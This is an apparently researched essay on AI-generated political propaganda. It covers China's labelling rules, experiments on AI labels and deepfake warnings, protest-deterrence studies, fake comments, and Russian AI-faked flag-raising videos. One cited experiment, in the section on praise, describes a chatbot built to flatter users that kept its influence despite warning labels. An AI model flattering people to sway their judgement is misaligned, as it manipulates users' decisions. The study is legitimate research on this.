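The China Internet Information Office's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) went out on 14 March 2025 to internet regulators, police and broadcasting bureaus in every province. According to an unofficial translation of the full text, AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), a company whose tool makes a video must add a visible label to the opening screen and a hidden one, with the company's name or code, to the file's data. Platforms check for the hidden label and tell viewers that the content is AI-generated if they find it, that it might be if only the uploader says so, and that they suspect it is if they only detect traces of AI. People who post AI content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove, forge or hide a label.

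Large companies complied quickly with China's AI labeling rules. Companies including Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and the chatbot maker DeepSeek introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools, according to Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025).

No article in the labelling rules exempts state media, but government departments enforce the rules, so they would have to act against the government's own publicity. A company may give a customer an unlabelled file if the customer accepts responsibility for labelling it and the company keeps a record for six months. A ministry could obtain an unlabelled film this way and not declare that it is AI-made.

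Viewers can also learn less from a label than it seems. The label shows that software made the pictures, but an AI-made film can celebrate a railway that exists. Take again 200 governments, half of them competent. Suppose every competent government has a real achievement to show, and half of them show it with AI while the other half film it. Ninety of the incompetent ones use AI to fake an achievement. If every AI film is labelled, a viewer who sees a label should put the chance that her government is competent at 50 in 140, or about 36 per cent. An unlabelled film should convince her completely, because only competent governments make one.

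Now suppose ten of the incompetent governments get their fakes shown without a label. A viewer who sees an unlabelled film should still be 83 per cent sure that her government is competent, compared with 53 per cent if no film carried a label. A labelling law that binds nearly everybody therefore benefits the few who can evade it, and the government that wrote the law is among the best placed to do so. The benefit shrinks if viewers suspect that the state ignores its own rules.

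CGTN, China's international state broadcaster, made a series called "Fractured America" with AI-generated pictures and voices, according to The Diplomat's *AI Propaganda and the China-US Race for Influence*. It showed American workers in turmoil, as part of a story in which China rises while the United States collapses. The series makes China look good only by comparison, and its audience was probably foreign, so it is weak evidence of how people in China would receive an openly AI-made film about their own railways.

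There is little evidence about how audiences respond. The Diplomat cites a Microsoft report that AI-made propaganda from Beijing drew more engagement online, but clicks and comments don't show that viewers believed it. *Combating deepfakes* (Zheng, Gui and Ou, 2026) tested warning labels of different colours and wording on 317 social media users in China. It measured their engagement with deepfake videos and willingness to check them, not their opinions of the government.

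### Labels that name the author

Most of the research outside China has used text. An early experiment, *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Stanford HAI, 2024), tested only whether machine-written propaganda could persuade people. Researchers took six articles from covert campaigns, probably Russian or Iranian, and had GPT-3, an early language model, write its own versions. One article claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall. Among 8,221 Americans, GPT-3's versions were nearly as persuasive as the originals. When people edited the instructions and picked the best results, GPT-3's versions were at least as persuasive. Language models have improved greatly since then, and later experiments have tested what happens when readers know who wrote the text.

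Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. Everyone rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading, and support rose by an average of 9.74 points. Nearly 95 per cent of the AI group believed the label, yet the group's average rise in support differed by only 0.11 points from that of people who saw no label. Given the margin of error, the label could have reduced the rise by at most 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the message's effect.

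This is good evidence that an AI label does little to weaken a policy argument, but I doubt that the finding applies to a video of a dam. Readers can weigh an argument for paying athletes without knowing who wrote it, and Gallegos and colleagues suggest that logical, fact-based text may be especially likely to stay persuasive when readers learn who its author is. A video of a dam contains no argument. It persuades people that the dam exists only if they think a camera recorded it, and people who believe the AI label won't think that.

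The flattering wording "expert AI model" may also have helped. Gallegos and colleagues had considered that an AI label might make a message more persuasive by suggesting technological sophistication. In a country proud of its AI industry, a film that openly advertises that it was made with AI might benefit from the label.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, did find that people rated an article as slightly less accurate when it was labelled as AI-made. They showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The sample was unusually good because the survey company had drawn its panel at random from postal addresses.

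The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It had no significant effect on support for the policy or on concern about misinformation in general. But Wang and colleagues had no comparison group that read nothing, so they can't show that the article persuaded anyone. If it didn't, there was no increase in support for the label to reduce.

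Before reading the article, half the participants also read a short explanation of what generative AI is and how news organisations use it. This made the label less damaging, whereas Wang and colleagues had expected the reverse. Their figures imply that the label lowered accuracy ratings by roughly a quarter of a point among people who had not read the explanation and by less than a tenth among those who had. They suspect that the explanation made AI seem normal. If so, the penalty may fade as AI-made material becomes routine, although the sceptical account predicts that experience with AI will make people warier.

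The closest test of promotional video comes from South Africa. Wack and Parry (2025), in *Synthetic Diversity*, studied a campaign for Western Cape independence, a cause associated with the white minority, after groups in the movement had used AI to invent non-white supporters. They remade one of the adverts with avatars of different ethnicities and showed the versions to people in the province. Half the videos carried the note "This video was created using AI tools." The analysis covered 875 responses, including those of a control group that saw no video.

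The label did not significantly change how warmly people felt towards the movement or how many of their neighbours they thought would vote for it. The result about neighbours matters for presumed influence, because an invented supporter can make a cause look popular even to people who dislike it. Black participants who saw a Black avatar estimated higher public support than those who saw another avatar, and the label did not remove that difference.

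The study was too small to show whether labelling the video as AI-made weakened its effect. On Wack and Parry's standardised scale, a Black avatar raised Black participants' own support by 0.10, which was not quite significant. The estimated effect of the label on personal support was −0.04, with a margin of error reaching about −0.11, so the label could have cancelled a gain of that size. Many viewers had also already guessed that the video was AI-made, rating the chance at 2.8 out of 4 on average, so the label told them nothing new.

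### Warnings that a video is fake

A warning that a video is a deepfake goes further than a note about the tools used, because it tells viewers that the events shown never happened. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested such warnings on videos they had made. In their first two experiments, Americans watched a minute of apparently secret footage in which John Carter, a fictional local official, admitted to taking a bribe. Some saw an actor in the part and others saw a deepfake with a different face. In a control version, noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. Viewers then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with zero marked "impossible to say".

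The second experiment, with 275 people, gave these average ratings:

| Warning before the video | Deepfake confession | Genuine confession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos" | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

Compared with the control group's average of −0.29, the deepfake raised the rating by 2.4 points among viewers who got no warning and by 0.9 points among those who got the specific warning. The warning thus left 37 per cent of the effect in place, a smaller share than survived the corrections in Xiang and Neo's study. This may be because a warning before the video works better than a correction after it, but a rating of one man's guilt is also very different from support for a government.

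Disbelief in the warning does not fully explain the video's remaining influence. Across both kinds of warning, 47 people who watched the deepfake agreed that it was fake. Their average was still 0.43, and 45 per cent of them relied on the video to conclude that Carter was guilty. But Carter is fictional, so nobody could be right or wrong about him. Some people may have reasoned that a story containing a bribery confession is probably about a bribe. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule out such explanations.

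The right-hand column supports the sceptical account. A general reminder that deepfakes exist cut the effect of the genuine confession by more than a quarter, even though it did not make people more likely to call the video a fake. Wrongly labelling the genuine video a deepfake cut its effect by 36 per cent. A Chinese platform that marks genuine footage of a dam as suspected AI could similarly weaken the effect of a real achievement.

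In a third experiment, with 223 British participants, Clark and Lewandowsky used a fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat and found much the same pattern.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a larger scale in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, with two experiments of 1,250 people each in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and some then watched an AI-generated witness name a local politician as the driver. The warning said that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was "likely to be false". It reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than people who saw no video did.

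In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Even warning viewers about the deepfake and telling them of the fraud convictions removed only about half of the video's effect. Warned viewers also trusted the voiceover less, which suggests that doubt about a fake spreads to the information around it. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that their label did not raise general concern about misinformation, but an icon at the foot of an article is much less alarming than a five-second warning about a deepfake.

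Surprisingly, British participants believed the AI witness more when she spoke with an Indian accent than with a British one. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people notice flaws more easily in a familiar accent. If they are right, a regime's fakes may convince foreigners more than its own citizens, unless the tools reproduce the local accent well.

Warnings may work better against fabricated achievements than against these accusations. Spearing and colleagues attribute the lasting influence of false claims partly to the gap that a warning leaves in a story. Viewers who disregard the witness no longer know who drove the car, so they are tempted to keep the only answer they had. A warning about a video of a fake dam leaves no such gap, because viewers can conclude that there is no dam.

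### Doubting the clip and judging the leader

Researchers often measure deception by asking whether a video seems credible. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) argue in *Beyond Credibility* that this overlooks misperceptions and changes in attitude. A viewer's judgement of whether a clip is true may not determine their opinion of the person in it.

*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues on more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. One video made the Democrat Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the US Capitol. A Dutch video made a moderate Christian Democrat appear to give an anti-immigrant speech. Viewers found both videos much less believable than genuine footage, yet they rated the politicians lower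 afterwards. Fact-checks made people believe the videos even less but did not repair the politicians' ratings. The damage had largely faded on its own by the end of the week.

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, reports more encouraging results for fact-checks. In a test of invented scandals on 2,085 people, fact-checks could reduce the harm to an innocent politician. Fake videos did substantial damage whether they were made with AI or older editing methods, but fakes in text alone did not. The label studies above may therefore not apply to video, since most of them used text.

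All of these videos attacked somebody, and I think praise is likely to be less effective. Viewers who decide that a tribute is fake will naturally suspect the leader it flatters, which gives them a reason to resent him, whereas they can blame a fake attack on the politician's enemies and see him as a victim. If praise does work the same way as attacks, a tribute that nobody believes could still make viewers feel slightly warmer towards the leader for a few days.

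Praise may also affect different people than attacks do. Hameleers and colleagues found that opinions of the politician fell most among people who had started with a favorable view, because the others already had a low opinion. Any gains from praise should come instead from people who are lukewarm about the leader.

In Hungary, politicians have used AI-made videos despite strong public dislike of the practice. In February 2026, during the election campaign, Viktor Orbán's Facebook page carried a dark, cinematic video in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, phones the opposition leader Péter Magyar to give him instructions. The accompanying text identified it as AI-made. *Synthetic Influence* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026) reports that the video had 1.8 million views on Orbán's page and 3.7 million on an allied one, largely through paid promotion. The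 governing side's videos described in the paper mostly attack the opposition rather than praise the government's record.

Demény and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Hungarians by telephone that March. Ninety per cent said that using such videos in politics was entirely unacceptable, too large a share to consist only of Orbán's opponents. Among those who had encountered AI-made political videos, 37 per cent had believed one and later learned that it was fake. Being open about the use of AI avoids that embarrassment, and the Indian creators whom Daepp and colleagues interviewed often made their use of it obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. But Demény and colleagues did not ask whether openly AI-made videos change votes, and people who condemn such videos may still be influenced by them.

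The best evidence for the affirmation view comes from a non-political experiment. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to agree with them. Some saw a banner saying that it was an AI, and others saw a banner warning that it tended to flatter. The plain AI notice had no measurable effect. The flattery warnings made people rate the chatbot as less objective, but they felt just as understood and cared for, and its advice influenced them about as much. People evidently like being told they are right even when they know that a machine says it to everyone. We can only guess whether the same holds for praise of one's country, which is less personal than advice about a quarrel with a friend.

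### A test inside an autocracy

No published experiment appears to have shown people living under an authoritarian government an AI-made video glorifying it and varied whether they knew how it was made. Zheng and colleagues worked in China but did not study support for the regime. Participants in the other studies were American, British, Dutch or South African, and could speak freely about the politicians concerned. Wack and Parry's adverts promoted a fringe movement that had no record in government to exaggerate.

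The experiment outlined earlier, with a fake video and a later correction, would not fill this gap, because it would not separate "AI made this" from "this did not happen". Doing so would take five groups:

- one sees no film about a dam;
- one sees an AI-made film of an invented dam, without a label;
- one sees the same film with the standard AI label;
- one sees it with the label and a sentence saying that the dam does not exist;
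- one sees an AI-made film of a real dam, with the label and a sentence confirming that the dam exists.

The two accounts make different predictions about what happens when viewers learn that the film is AI-made and the dam does not exist. Researchers would ask all participants whether the government had recently built a large dam, how competent they thought the government was, how proud they felt of the country, and whether they wanted to see more films like this one.

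| Question | If viewers treat the film as evidence | If supporters watch for comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Does the dam exist? | Belief collapses | Belief falls, perhaps less |
| Is the government competent? | The rating returns to that of people who saw no film, or drops below it | Supporters' rating hardly moves |
| Are you proud of the country? | Any gain disappears | Most of the gain survives |
| Would you watch more? | Fewer people would | Supporters still would |

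The question about competence matters most for performance legitimacy. If a label left pride intact but removed the rise in perceived competence, the film would please people without persuading them that the government delivers. Responses to the film of the real dam would show whether a label reduces the credit a government gets for something it did build.

Such a study needs a large sample. Suppose the unlabelled film raised support by 6.6 points, as the false growth figure did in Xiang and Neo's study, and that answers varied about as much as they seem to have in that study. Detecting the effect of a label that removed half of that gain would take about 360 people in each group. If the label removed only a fifth, roughly the largest loss consistent with Gallegos and colleagues' results, it would take more than 2,000. Comparing supporters with everyone else, which is needed to test one account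 against the other, would take about four times as many people.

Running it would also be awkward. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) showed Americans videos favourable to China, then referred them to Amnesty International for more critical views. A Chinese survey company could hardly refer its participants there. China's rules also forbid maliciously hiding an AI label. Research is presumably not malicious, but few companies would want to argue that with a regulator.

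Researchers could avoid that problem by giving every group that sees a film a lawful label and varying how noticeable it is. Some viewers would see a small mark beside the player, and others would see a full screen of text before the film starts. Spearing and colleagues point out that their warning stayed on screen by itself for at least five seconds, while real labels are often easy to miss. The comparison would also show whether the labels Chinese viewers now see every day have any effect.

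## Does a show of power still deter when it costs little?

A regime that wants people to fear it may not mind its videos being labelled as AI-made, since it does not need anyone to believe them. But it could be a problem that the videos are cheap, because according to the signalling theory set out earlier, a display of power deters people only while they think a weak government could not afford one. Studies testing whether such displays make people less willing to protest have all used genuine government or state-media material.

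### Less willing to protest

Huang showed Chinese respondents the poem to Xi Jinping, the attack on the property tycoon or the report on the New Year gala. They were less willing to join a "collective walk" than people who read no propaganda, by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 12 points. They also answered five questions about the country, its government and moving abroad less favourably, by nearly four points on average.

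The gala report was the blandest of the three messages, and it did not significantly worsen opinions of the regime. It still reduced willingness to protest by 5.9 points, compared with 6.7 for the poem and 8.4 for the attack. Huang argues that a state looks powerful when it can get away with an obvious exaggeration. If so, propaganda can deter people without alienating them, which would weaken the Carters' argument that absurd praise shows power because it alienates. But each group had only about 150 people, so the differences between the messages' effects could be due to chance.

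Huang did not ask respondents how strong they thought the government was, so the experiment supports the signalling theory only indirectly. Reading an attack on a government critic may also have made people warier of admitting that they would protest. They did rate the government lower, but giving it a low rating in a survey is safer than saying they would protest.

Similar experiments in Venezuela and Turkey, which both had an organised opposition, found a similar effect, according to *The dark logic of visual strongman propaganda*, by Lutscher, Dræge and colleagues. Opponents of the government became six to seven points less willing to protest. The Venezuelan experiment, in 2020, used government pictures, and those that highlighted the army's support for the government deterred protest most. In Turkey, participants watched a three-minute government video about national resistance, from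 the First World War to the failed coup of 2016, while a comparison group watched a slideshow of nature. The first Turkish survey, of 2,312 people, took place in late 2022, when politics was fairly calm.

By contrast, the video gave supporters of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan a stronger sense of belonging to society and made them more willing to post in support of the government.

Part of the Turkish result may reflect opponents' caution in answering the survey. Half of the opponents who saw the propaganda thought the government was running the survey, compared with 16 per cent of those who saw the nature slideshow. The researchers found broadly similar effects among people who suspected this and people who did not. A list experiment also suggested that opponents could answer the protest question openly, but the researchers ran it only in their second survey, when the video no longer had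 a clear deterrent effect for caution to explain.

### When deterrence fails

The second Turkish survey, of 3,974 people, took place in April and May 2023, during a close presidential campaign. Some people saw the same video and others saw a nationalist march about Turkish history. Both still made opponents angrier and more anxious, but neither significantly reduced their willingness to protest. Lutscher and colleagues conclude that propaganda fails to deter opponents who have already mobilised. Other explanations are possible, since everyone had already seen similar material during the campaign and the most frightened opponents may have declined to take part in the survey. The march made governing-party voters more willing to join pro-government rallies.

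Harsh propaganda also failed to deter protest when China suddenly abandoned zero-COVID. Yang and Zhu asked the people who had read Xinhua's messages whether they would join a protest against a seven-day local lockdown. The soft messages made no difference. A harsh message ordering the country to reopen did not significantly reduce willingness to protest either, and it made people more likely to think the state would see such a protest as rightful. Since Beijing now opposed lockdowns, someone who marched against a local official could claim to be on Beijing's side.

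People who read a harsh defence of zero-COVID and then the harsh order to reopen became about four points out of 100 less willing to protest. Yang and Zhu suggest that a government looks dominant when it reverses itself in the same commanding tone. The gap between the two harsh treatments is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it may be due to chance.

In the United States, a display of power made opponents more willing to protest. In June 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests, researchers showed 1,019 adults pairs of official pictures of President Donald Trump. One picture showed him walking with senior officials, another addressing security forces and a third at his desk. Trump's opponents were more willing to protest after seeing either of the first two than after seeing him at his desk.

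The table shows the change in willingness to protest on a 100-point scale. The Chinese figures cover all respondents, and the others cover only opponents of the government.

| Place and time | Material | Change in willingness to protest |
|---|---|---|
| China, April 2016 | Hard propaganda | −7 |
| Venezuela, 2020 | Pictures stressing coercive power | −6 to −7 |
| Turkey, late 2022 | Nationalist video | −6 to −7 |
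| Turkey, spring 2023 | Two nationalist videos | No clear change |
| China, December 2022 | Harsh order to reopen | No clear change |
| China, December 2022 | Harsh defence of lockdowns, then harsh order to reopen | −4 |
| United States, June 2020 | Pictures with officials or security forces | +5 to +8 |

The American opponents rated the picture with the security forces as stronger than the one at the desk. But they had a constitutional right to protest and less reason to fear punishment. So looking strong seems to deter people only if they also expect the government to punish them.

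If a picture of state power deters by reminding people of police they already fear, a cheap AI-made one might work just as well. But a photograph can also be evidence that an event took place. A photograph of generals posing beside a president shows that they turned up, which matters if people doubt the army's loyalty. An AI-made picture of the same scene isn't evidence that they were there.

The experiments also put propaganda in front of people who might normally avoid it. Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela used to take over the public airwaves without warning for official broadcasts. *The Limits of Propaganda*, a study of television ratings, reports that the audience fell most among people who had been watching news on opposition channels, and that it fell more among viewers with cable, who had other things to watch. The opposition viewers were the people a government would most want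 to deter. But even those who switched off had seen that Chávez could interrupt every public channel at once. Someone who scrolls past an AI-made video doesn't see the government exercise that kind of control.

### Staying at home because of other people

Protest is dangerous for a few people and safer for a crowd, so each person's decision depends on what she expects others to do. The economist Timur Kuran used examples like this one to explain the revolutions of 1989. Suppose ten people all want to march, and they decide the night before. The first will go alone, the second needs one companion, the third needs two, and so on. If they all know this, all ten march. If the second person wrongly thinks that propaganda has won over the first, she stays home. The third was counting on her, so he stays home too, and so do the other seven, even though none of them likes the government any better.

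This is presumed influence. Huang and a colleague tested it in 2018 on 895 Chinese internet users. Some saw one of four pieces of state propaganda, including a polished one-minute video about China's achievements and an article praising its space programme. Everyone gave their own views, then guessed how an average person who had seen the same material would answer.

Propaganda raised people's own support for the regime by 3.9 points, after adjusting for differences between the groups, but raised their estimate of other people's support by 9.2 points. It did not change how stable they thought the regime was, yet they expected others to think it more stable and to be less willing to protest.

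Respondents' own willingness to protest did not change overall. The researchers estimate that pessimism about other people held respondents back, but that some of the messages directly made them readier to protest by about as much, perhaps because praise of China's greatness made local injustice seem more intolerable. But the researchers randomly assigned only the propaganda, not people's beliefs about others, so pessimism and reluctance to protest may be linked because frightened people assume that everyone else is frightened too. The researchers' checks suggest that a hidden factor would have to be fairly strong to explain the result away. The study is still much better evidence that propaganda changes people's beliefs about others than that it deters them from protesting.

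### View counts, comments and bots

The 2018 experiment asked people to imagine that the average person had seen the same material. Someone watching a video alone on a phone can't be sure of that, but can infer it from the view count. If the president's new railway has a million views and approving comments, the viewer may conclude that much of the city has seen it and liked it. Cheap production lets a regime or its admirers repeat this impression across hundreds of videos. The count may mislead even without fraud, because it can include foreigners and repeat views.

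Faking the public's reaction may also take little effort. In a 2021 article, Thomas Zerback and Florian Töpfl tested forged comments under online news items about three subjects, including the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. According to the University of Passau's *New article published*, just a few of these comments shifted readers' impressions of public opinion in the direction the forger intended.

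The effect should weaken when readers know that bots (automated accounts) can post such comments. Suppose a video has 1,000 comments, of which 900 praise the president. A reader who thinks they are all genuine will conclude that 90 per cent of commenters approve of him. If she learns that bots posted 800 of the flattering comments, she can work out that the 200 real commenters are evenly split. If she knows only that there are many bots, the comments are nearly useless to her, because she can't tell whether the real audience loves the president or hates him.

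A citizen who suspects that bots wrote the comments she reads online will not protest if she thinks her neighbours still trust them. She needs to know that her neighbours know about the bots too. A report that everyone hears, and that everyone knows others have heard, should therefore do more to encourage her to protest than a fact-check she reads alone. A censor who can't keep people from suspecting the bots may still keep them from learning how many others share their suspicion.

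Warnings may also do less than this reasoning implies. Zerback and Töpfl tried three ways of preparing readers for forged comments, and only one worked, only briefly. The AI label in Wack and Parry's South African study, described earlier, did not significantly change how popular the cause looked. Neither study concerned a ruler's achievements, but both give reason to doubt that people will quickly learn to ignore fake supporters.

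### When looking popular makes a leader popular

People may also support a leader because others seem to. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues tested this in *Endogenous Popularity* (2024), using four Russian surveys from 2020 and 2021. About two-thirds of Russians then supported Vladimir Putin, down from 80 per cent or more in the years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Some respondents read that his support was strong and stable. Others read that only about two-thirds of Russians supported him and that his rating had fallen. A control group read neither.

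The unflattering description reduced support by 6 to 11 points, depending on the survey, while the flattering one made no significant difference. The researchers added a list experiment to one survey to check whether people had merely become more willing to admit their doubts. That survey had more than 14,000 usable answers, enough to make the method informative. The estimated drop was 12 points, which suggests that many respondents did change their minds.

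Buckley and colleagues suggest that the flattering description had no effect because most people already believed it. The figure they cite does not support this well, since only about 42 per cent of Russians in a December 2021 survey thought that most citizens supported the president. Another explanation they offer is that people may pay more attention to bad news.

If the same pattern holds elsewhere, fake crowds and admiring comments will do little for a ruler whom people already think popular. They could be more useful to one who is losing support, because they might keep the public from noticing. Hiding the loss also makes exposure riskier, since people who learn that a president's online admirers are bots also learn that he may be less popular than he looked. News of that kind lowered Putin's support by several points. Nobody appears to have tested whether exposing fake fans has the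 same effect.

Some of the support that follows apparent popularity is pretence. In *Authoritarian Rallying as Reputational Cascade*, the political scientist Henry Hale studied the jump in Putin's ratings after the annexation of Crimea, using a list experiment and a survey that questioned the same people before and after the jump. He concludes that three-quarters of those who rallied to Putin were pretending to some degree. Such pretence still makes the majority look larger to everyone else.

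### An experiment on price

None of these researchers varied how much a display cost to make or what viewers knew about the cost. Their respondents saw material released by a government or its media, usually in a familiar official style. The results therefore can't show whether people would fear the same display less if they knew an amateur could produce it.

Testing this would not require lying to anyone. Researchers could start with a real government film that had needed soldiers, aircraft and a large crew, and divide opponents of the government into five groups:

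- one watches a film about nature;
- one watches the government's film with no comment;
- one watches it and reads a true account of what it took to make;
- one watches it and reads, also truthfully, that one person with AI tools could now make something similar for a few hundred dollars;
- one watches an AI-made imitation, labelled as such.

Everyone would then say how strong they thought the government was and whether they would protest. They would also estimate how many of their neighbours would protest and how many knew that such films had become cheap.

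If people judge strength by cost, the note about AI should make the real film less of a deterrent, and the labelled imitation should deter hardly anyone. If the film only reminds people of police they already fear, all four groups that watch a version of it should be about equally reluctant to protest. If presumed influence matters most, the note should have little effect on viewers who think their neighbours haven't heard the news.

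A second experiment could show everyone the same film but vary what they learn about its distribution. Some would learn that the government had ordered every television station to show it, and others that the government had only posted it online. If only the compulsory broadcast deterred people, the signal would come mostly from the government's control of the channels, which AI does not make cheaper.

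The experiments would need large samples. The Turkish video of 2022 reduced opponents' willingness to protest by 0.22 standard deviations. It would take about 320 opponents per group to detect that the note about AI had removed all of that effect, and about 1,300 to detect that it had removed half. With five groups, and opponents making up a little over half of those surveyed, the first experiment would need nearly 12,000 people to detect that half the effect was gone, almost twice as many as the two Turkish surveys combined.

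The experiment would also need to run in a calm period. The Turkish videos had no clear deterrent effect during the election campaign, so a test at such a time could not show whether a note about cost weakens deterrence. The researchers in Turkey chose films without explicit violence or threats, to avoid distressing people. A regime with AI tools can fabricate footage of a crowd being crushed, but an ethics committee is unlikely to let researchers test how well such footage deters people.

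## Russia: does a steady flow of falsehood cost the state belief?

Most of the experiments described so far showed people one message and questioned them within minutes. Russians have had about two decades of state-controlled national television, and since 2022 they have also heard regular claims of victory in a war that few of them can see. Russia is therefore a good place to look for evidence that people eventually stop believing a government that keeps misleading them. AI has recently made it cheaper for mayors, army units and bloggers, as well as the Kremlin, to mislead them.

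### AI on Russian screens

Since August 2025 the Defence Ministry's television channel, Zvezda, has shown *PolitUkladchik*, a weekly satire that it advertises as made by AI. An avatar modelled on a Russian journalist presents the programme. It has depicted the French president, Emmanuel Macron, in hair curlers and a pink robe and Donald Trump talking about golden toilets, according to 404 Media's *Russian State TV Launches AI-Generated News Satire Show*. Worldcrunch describes its audience as mainly Russian.

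One episode included fake interviews with Trump and the European Commission's Ursula von der Leyen, captioned throughout as AI-generated, according to GDELT Project's *A Deepfake First*. A week later the programme ran fake interviews with Macron and the former British prime minister Boris Johnson without a caption, and mentioned AI only once, at the start, according to GDELT Project's *Russian Television "Interviews" Deepfake Macron & Boris*. The interviews ridicule foreigners and don't credit the Russian government with any achievements. Shirikov found that Putin's supporters were readiest to believe stories attacking the West.

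Regional officials come closer to producing glorifying content. In July 2026 the Telegram channel Mash reported that they had spent tens of millions of roubles on AI-made videos, including superhero clips and one showing a mayor as a saviour, according to Life.ru's *От супергеройских роликов до мэра-спасителя* (2026). Critics complained of strange images and software errors. Ten million roubles, about $120,000, would buy nine days of continuous video at the 2025 prices given earlier, so most of the money presumably went on something other than generating pictures. Life.ru receives money from a Russian ministry, which suggests that the state tolerates mockery of its local officials.

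Images that look AI-generated can also offend people who share the sentiment behind them. In Volgograd, a resident complained about a poster for Victory Day, the May holiday that marks the defeat of Nazi Germany. The soldiers had blurred faces and crooked buttons, and the resident asked why anyone would use AI for such an occasion. The authorities attributed the blurring to "painterly stylistics", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Volgograd authorities defend apparent AI use after residents spot telltale signs* (2026).

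Yet AI has also spread into mourning. Clips of soldiers killed in Ukraine show them smiling, speaking or walking towards heaven. The animation costs about $30, and the voice costs another $30. Kohanets, in *Russia's Deepfake Male Faces Flood Social Media*, a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post report, calls the clips propaganda that presents the deaths as noble.

Russian portrayals of the occupied Ukrainian cities rely less on AI. CNN (2025) found that "blogger schools" with ties to the Russian state train residents of Mariupol, including schoolchildren, to make videos about the renewal of the city, which Russian forces largely destroyed in 2022. DFRLab's *Manufacturing reality* (2025) describes pro-Russian TikTok accounts that post similar tours of supposedly rebuilt streets. Full Fact's *Photo does not show reconstruction of Mariupol in Ukraine* identified the building in one photograph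 of "new" Mariupol as a school in the Russian city of Saratov, more than 450 miles away.

But some of the new housing exists. DW reports that a Russian contractor cleared blocks destroyed in the war and built high-rise flats in their place. Real footage of those flats can still mislead viewers if it leaves out the people who lived in the old blocks, so AI adds little when a government has something real to film.

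### Flags over villages the army had not taken

Russia's clearest fabricated achievements are military. Between June and August 2026, Russian sources posted at least 35 videos of soldiers raising flags that analysts suspected had been altered with AI (eight in June, 13 in July and 14 in August), according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026). Detection software confirmed at least ten of the 35 with high confidence.

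The makers of these fake videos start with real drone footage of the village they want to claim, then use a video model to add a soldier with a flag. Because the footage matches the location, analysts have to look for errors in the soldier instead. The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains* reports that in a video from Bilyi Kolodiaz, in Ukraine's Kharkiv region, one researcher calculated that the soldier was about three metres wide, and that the soldier then vanished from the frame.

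In September 2025, Russian soldiers were already staging such scenes by slipping into villages their army did not hold and raising flags for the camera. They hoped that the people who map the war online would mark the villages as Russian. Each video risked a soldier's life and was at least evidence that somebody had reached the village, whereas AI can generate a similar scene without putting a soldier at risk.

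The Institute for the Study of War thinks that some bloggers and a minority of units make the altered videos on their own initiative, but such videos have also appeared in official claims. In October 2026 the Defence Ministry published a video of a Russian flag in the town of Dobropillia, and the investigator Ruslan Leviev pointed to signs of editing, such as the flag's unnatural movement. UNN's *российские генералы начали показывать Путину фейковые победы в Украине* (2026), a Ukrainian agency's summary of a Financial Times report, also compares Russia's claimed gains with outside estimates. Putin said in September that Russia had taken 6,500 square kilometres since the start of the year. Independent analysts put the figure at 1,500 at most, and the Institute for the Study of War put Russia's net gain from January to October at 119.

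Pro-Russian accounts have also invented Ukrainian defeats. According to GADMO (2026), a German-language fact-checking network, they spread dozens of AI-made images and videos from November 2025 that showed supposed Ukrainian soldiers weeping or laying down their arms, and many of these got millions of views. Many of the viewers may not have been Russian.

### Deceiving the people in charge

The Financial Times' sources close to Putin think generals are probably passing him AI-generated videos of fake successes in Ukraine. One of them described how a claim reaches him, according to The Moscow Times' *Генералы начали передавать Путину сгенерированные ИИ видео о фейковых успехах в Украине* (2026). In that account, someone reports that he has taken a village, and a colonel boasts of it to a general. The news then passes through a lieutenant general and the General Staff to the president. By then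 the troops have retreated. Orders follow to attack the next position from a place Russia does not hold, and both sides lose many men.

Units that fake victories often have failures to hide. A blogger credited Russia's 36th Motorized Rifle Brigade with seizing seven villages more than ten kilometres beyond the real front line. A Ukrainian military observer had reported in March that the brigade's superiors had caught it exaggerating. After the Bilyi Kolodiaz video, a general reportedly dismissed the commander of the regiment involved. In early December 2026 the analyst Rob Lee reported that another regimental commander had been removed. The Institute for the Study of War could not tell whether this was a serious attempt at reform or an isolated case (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026)).

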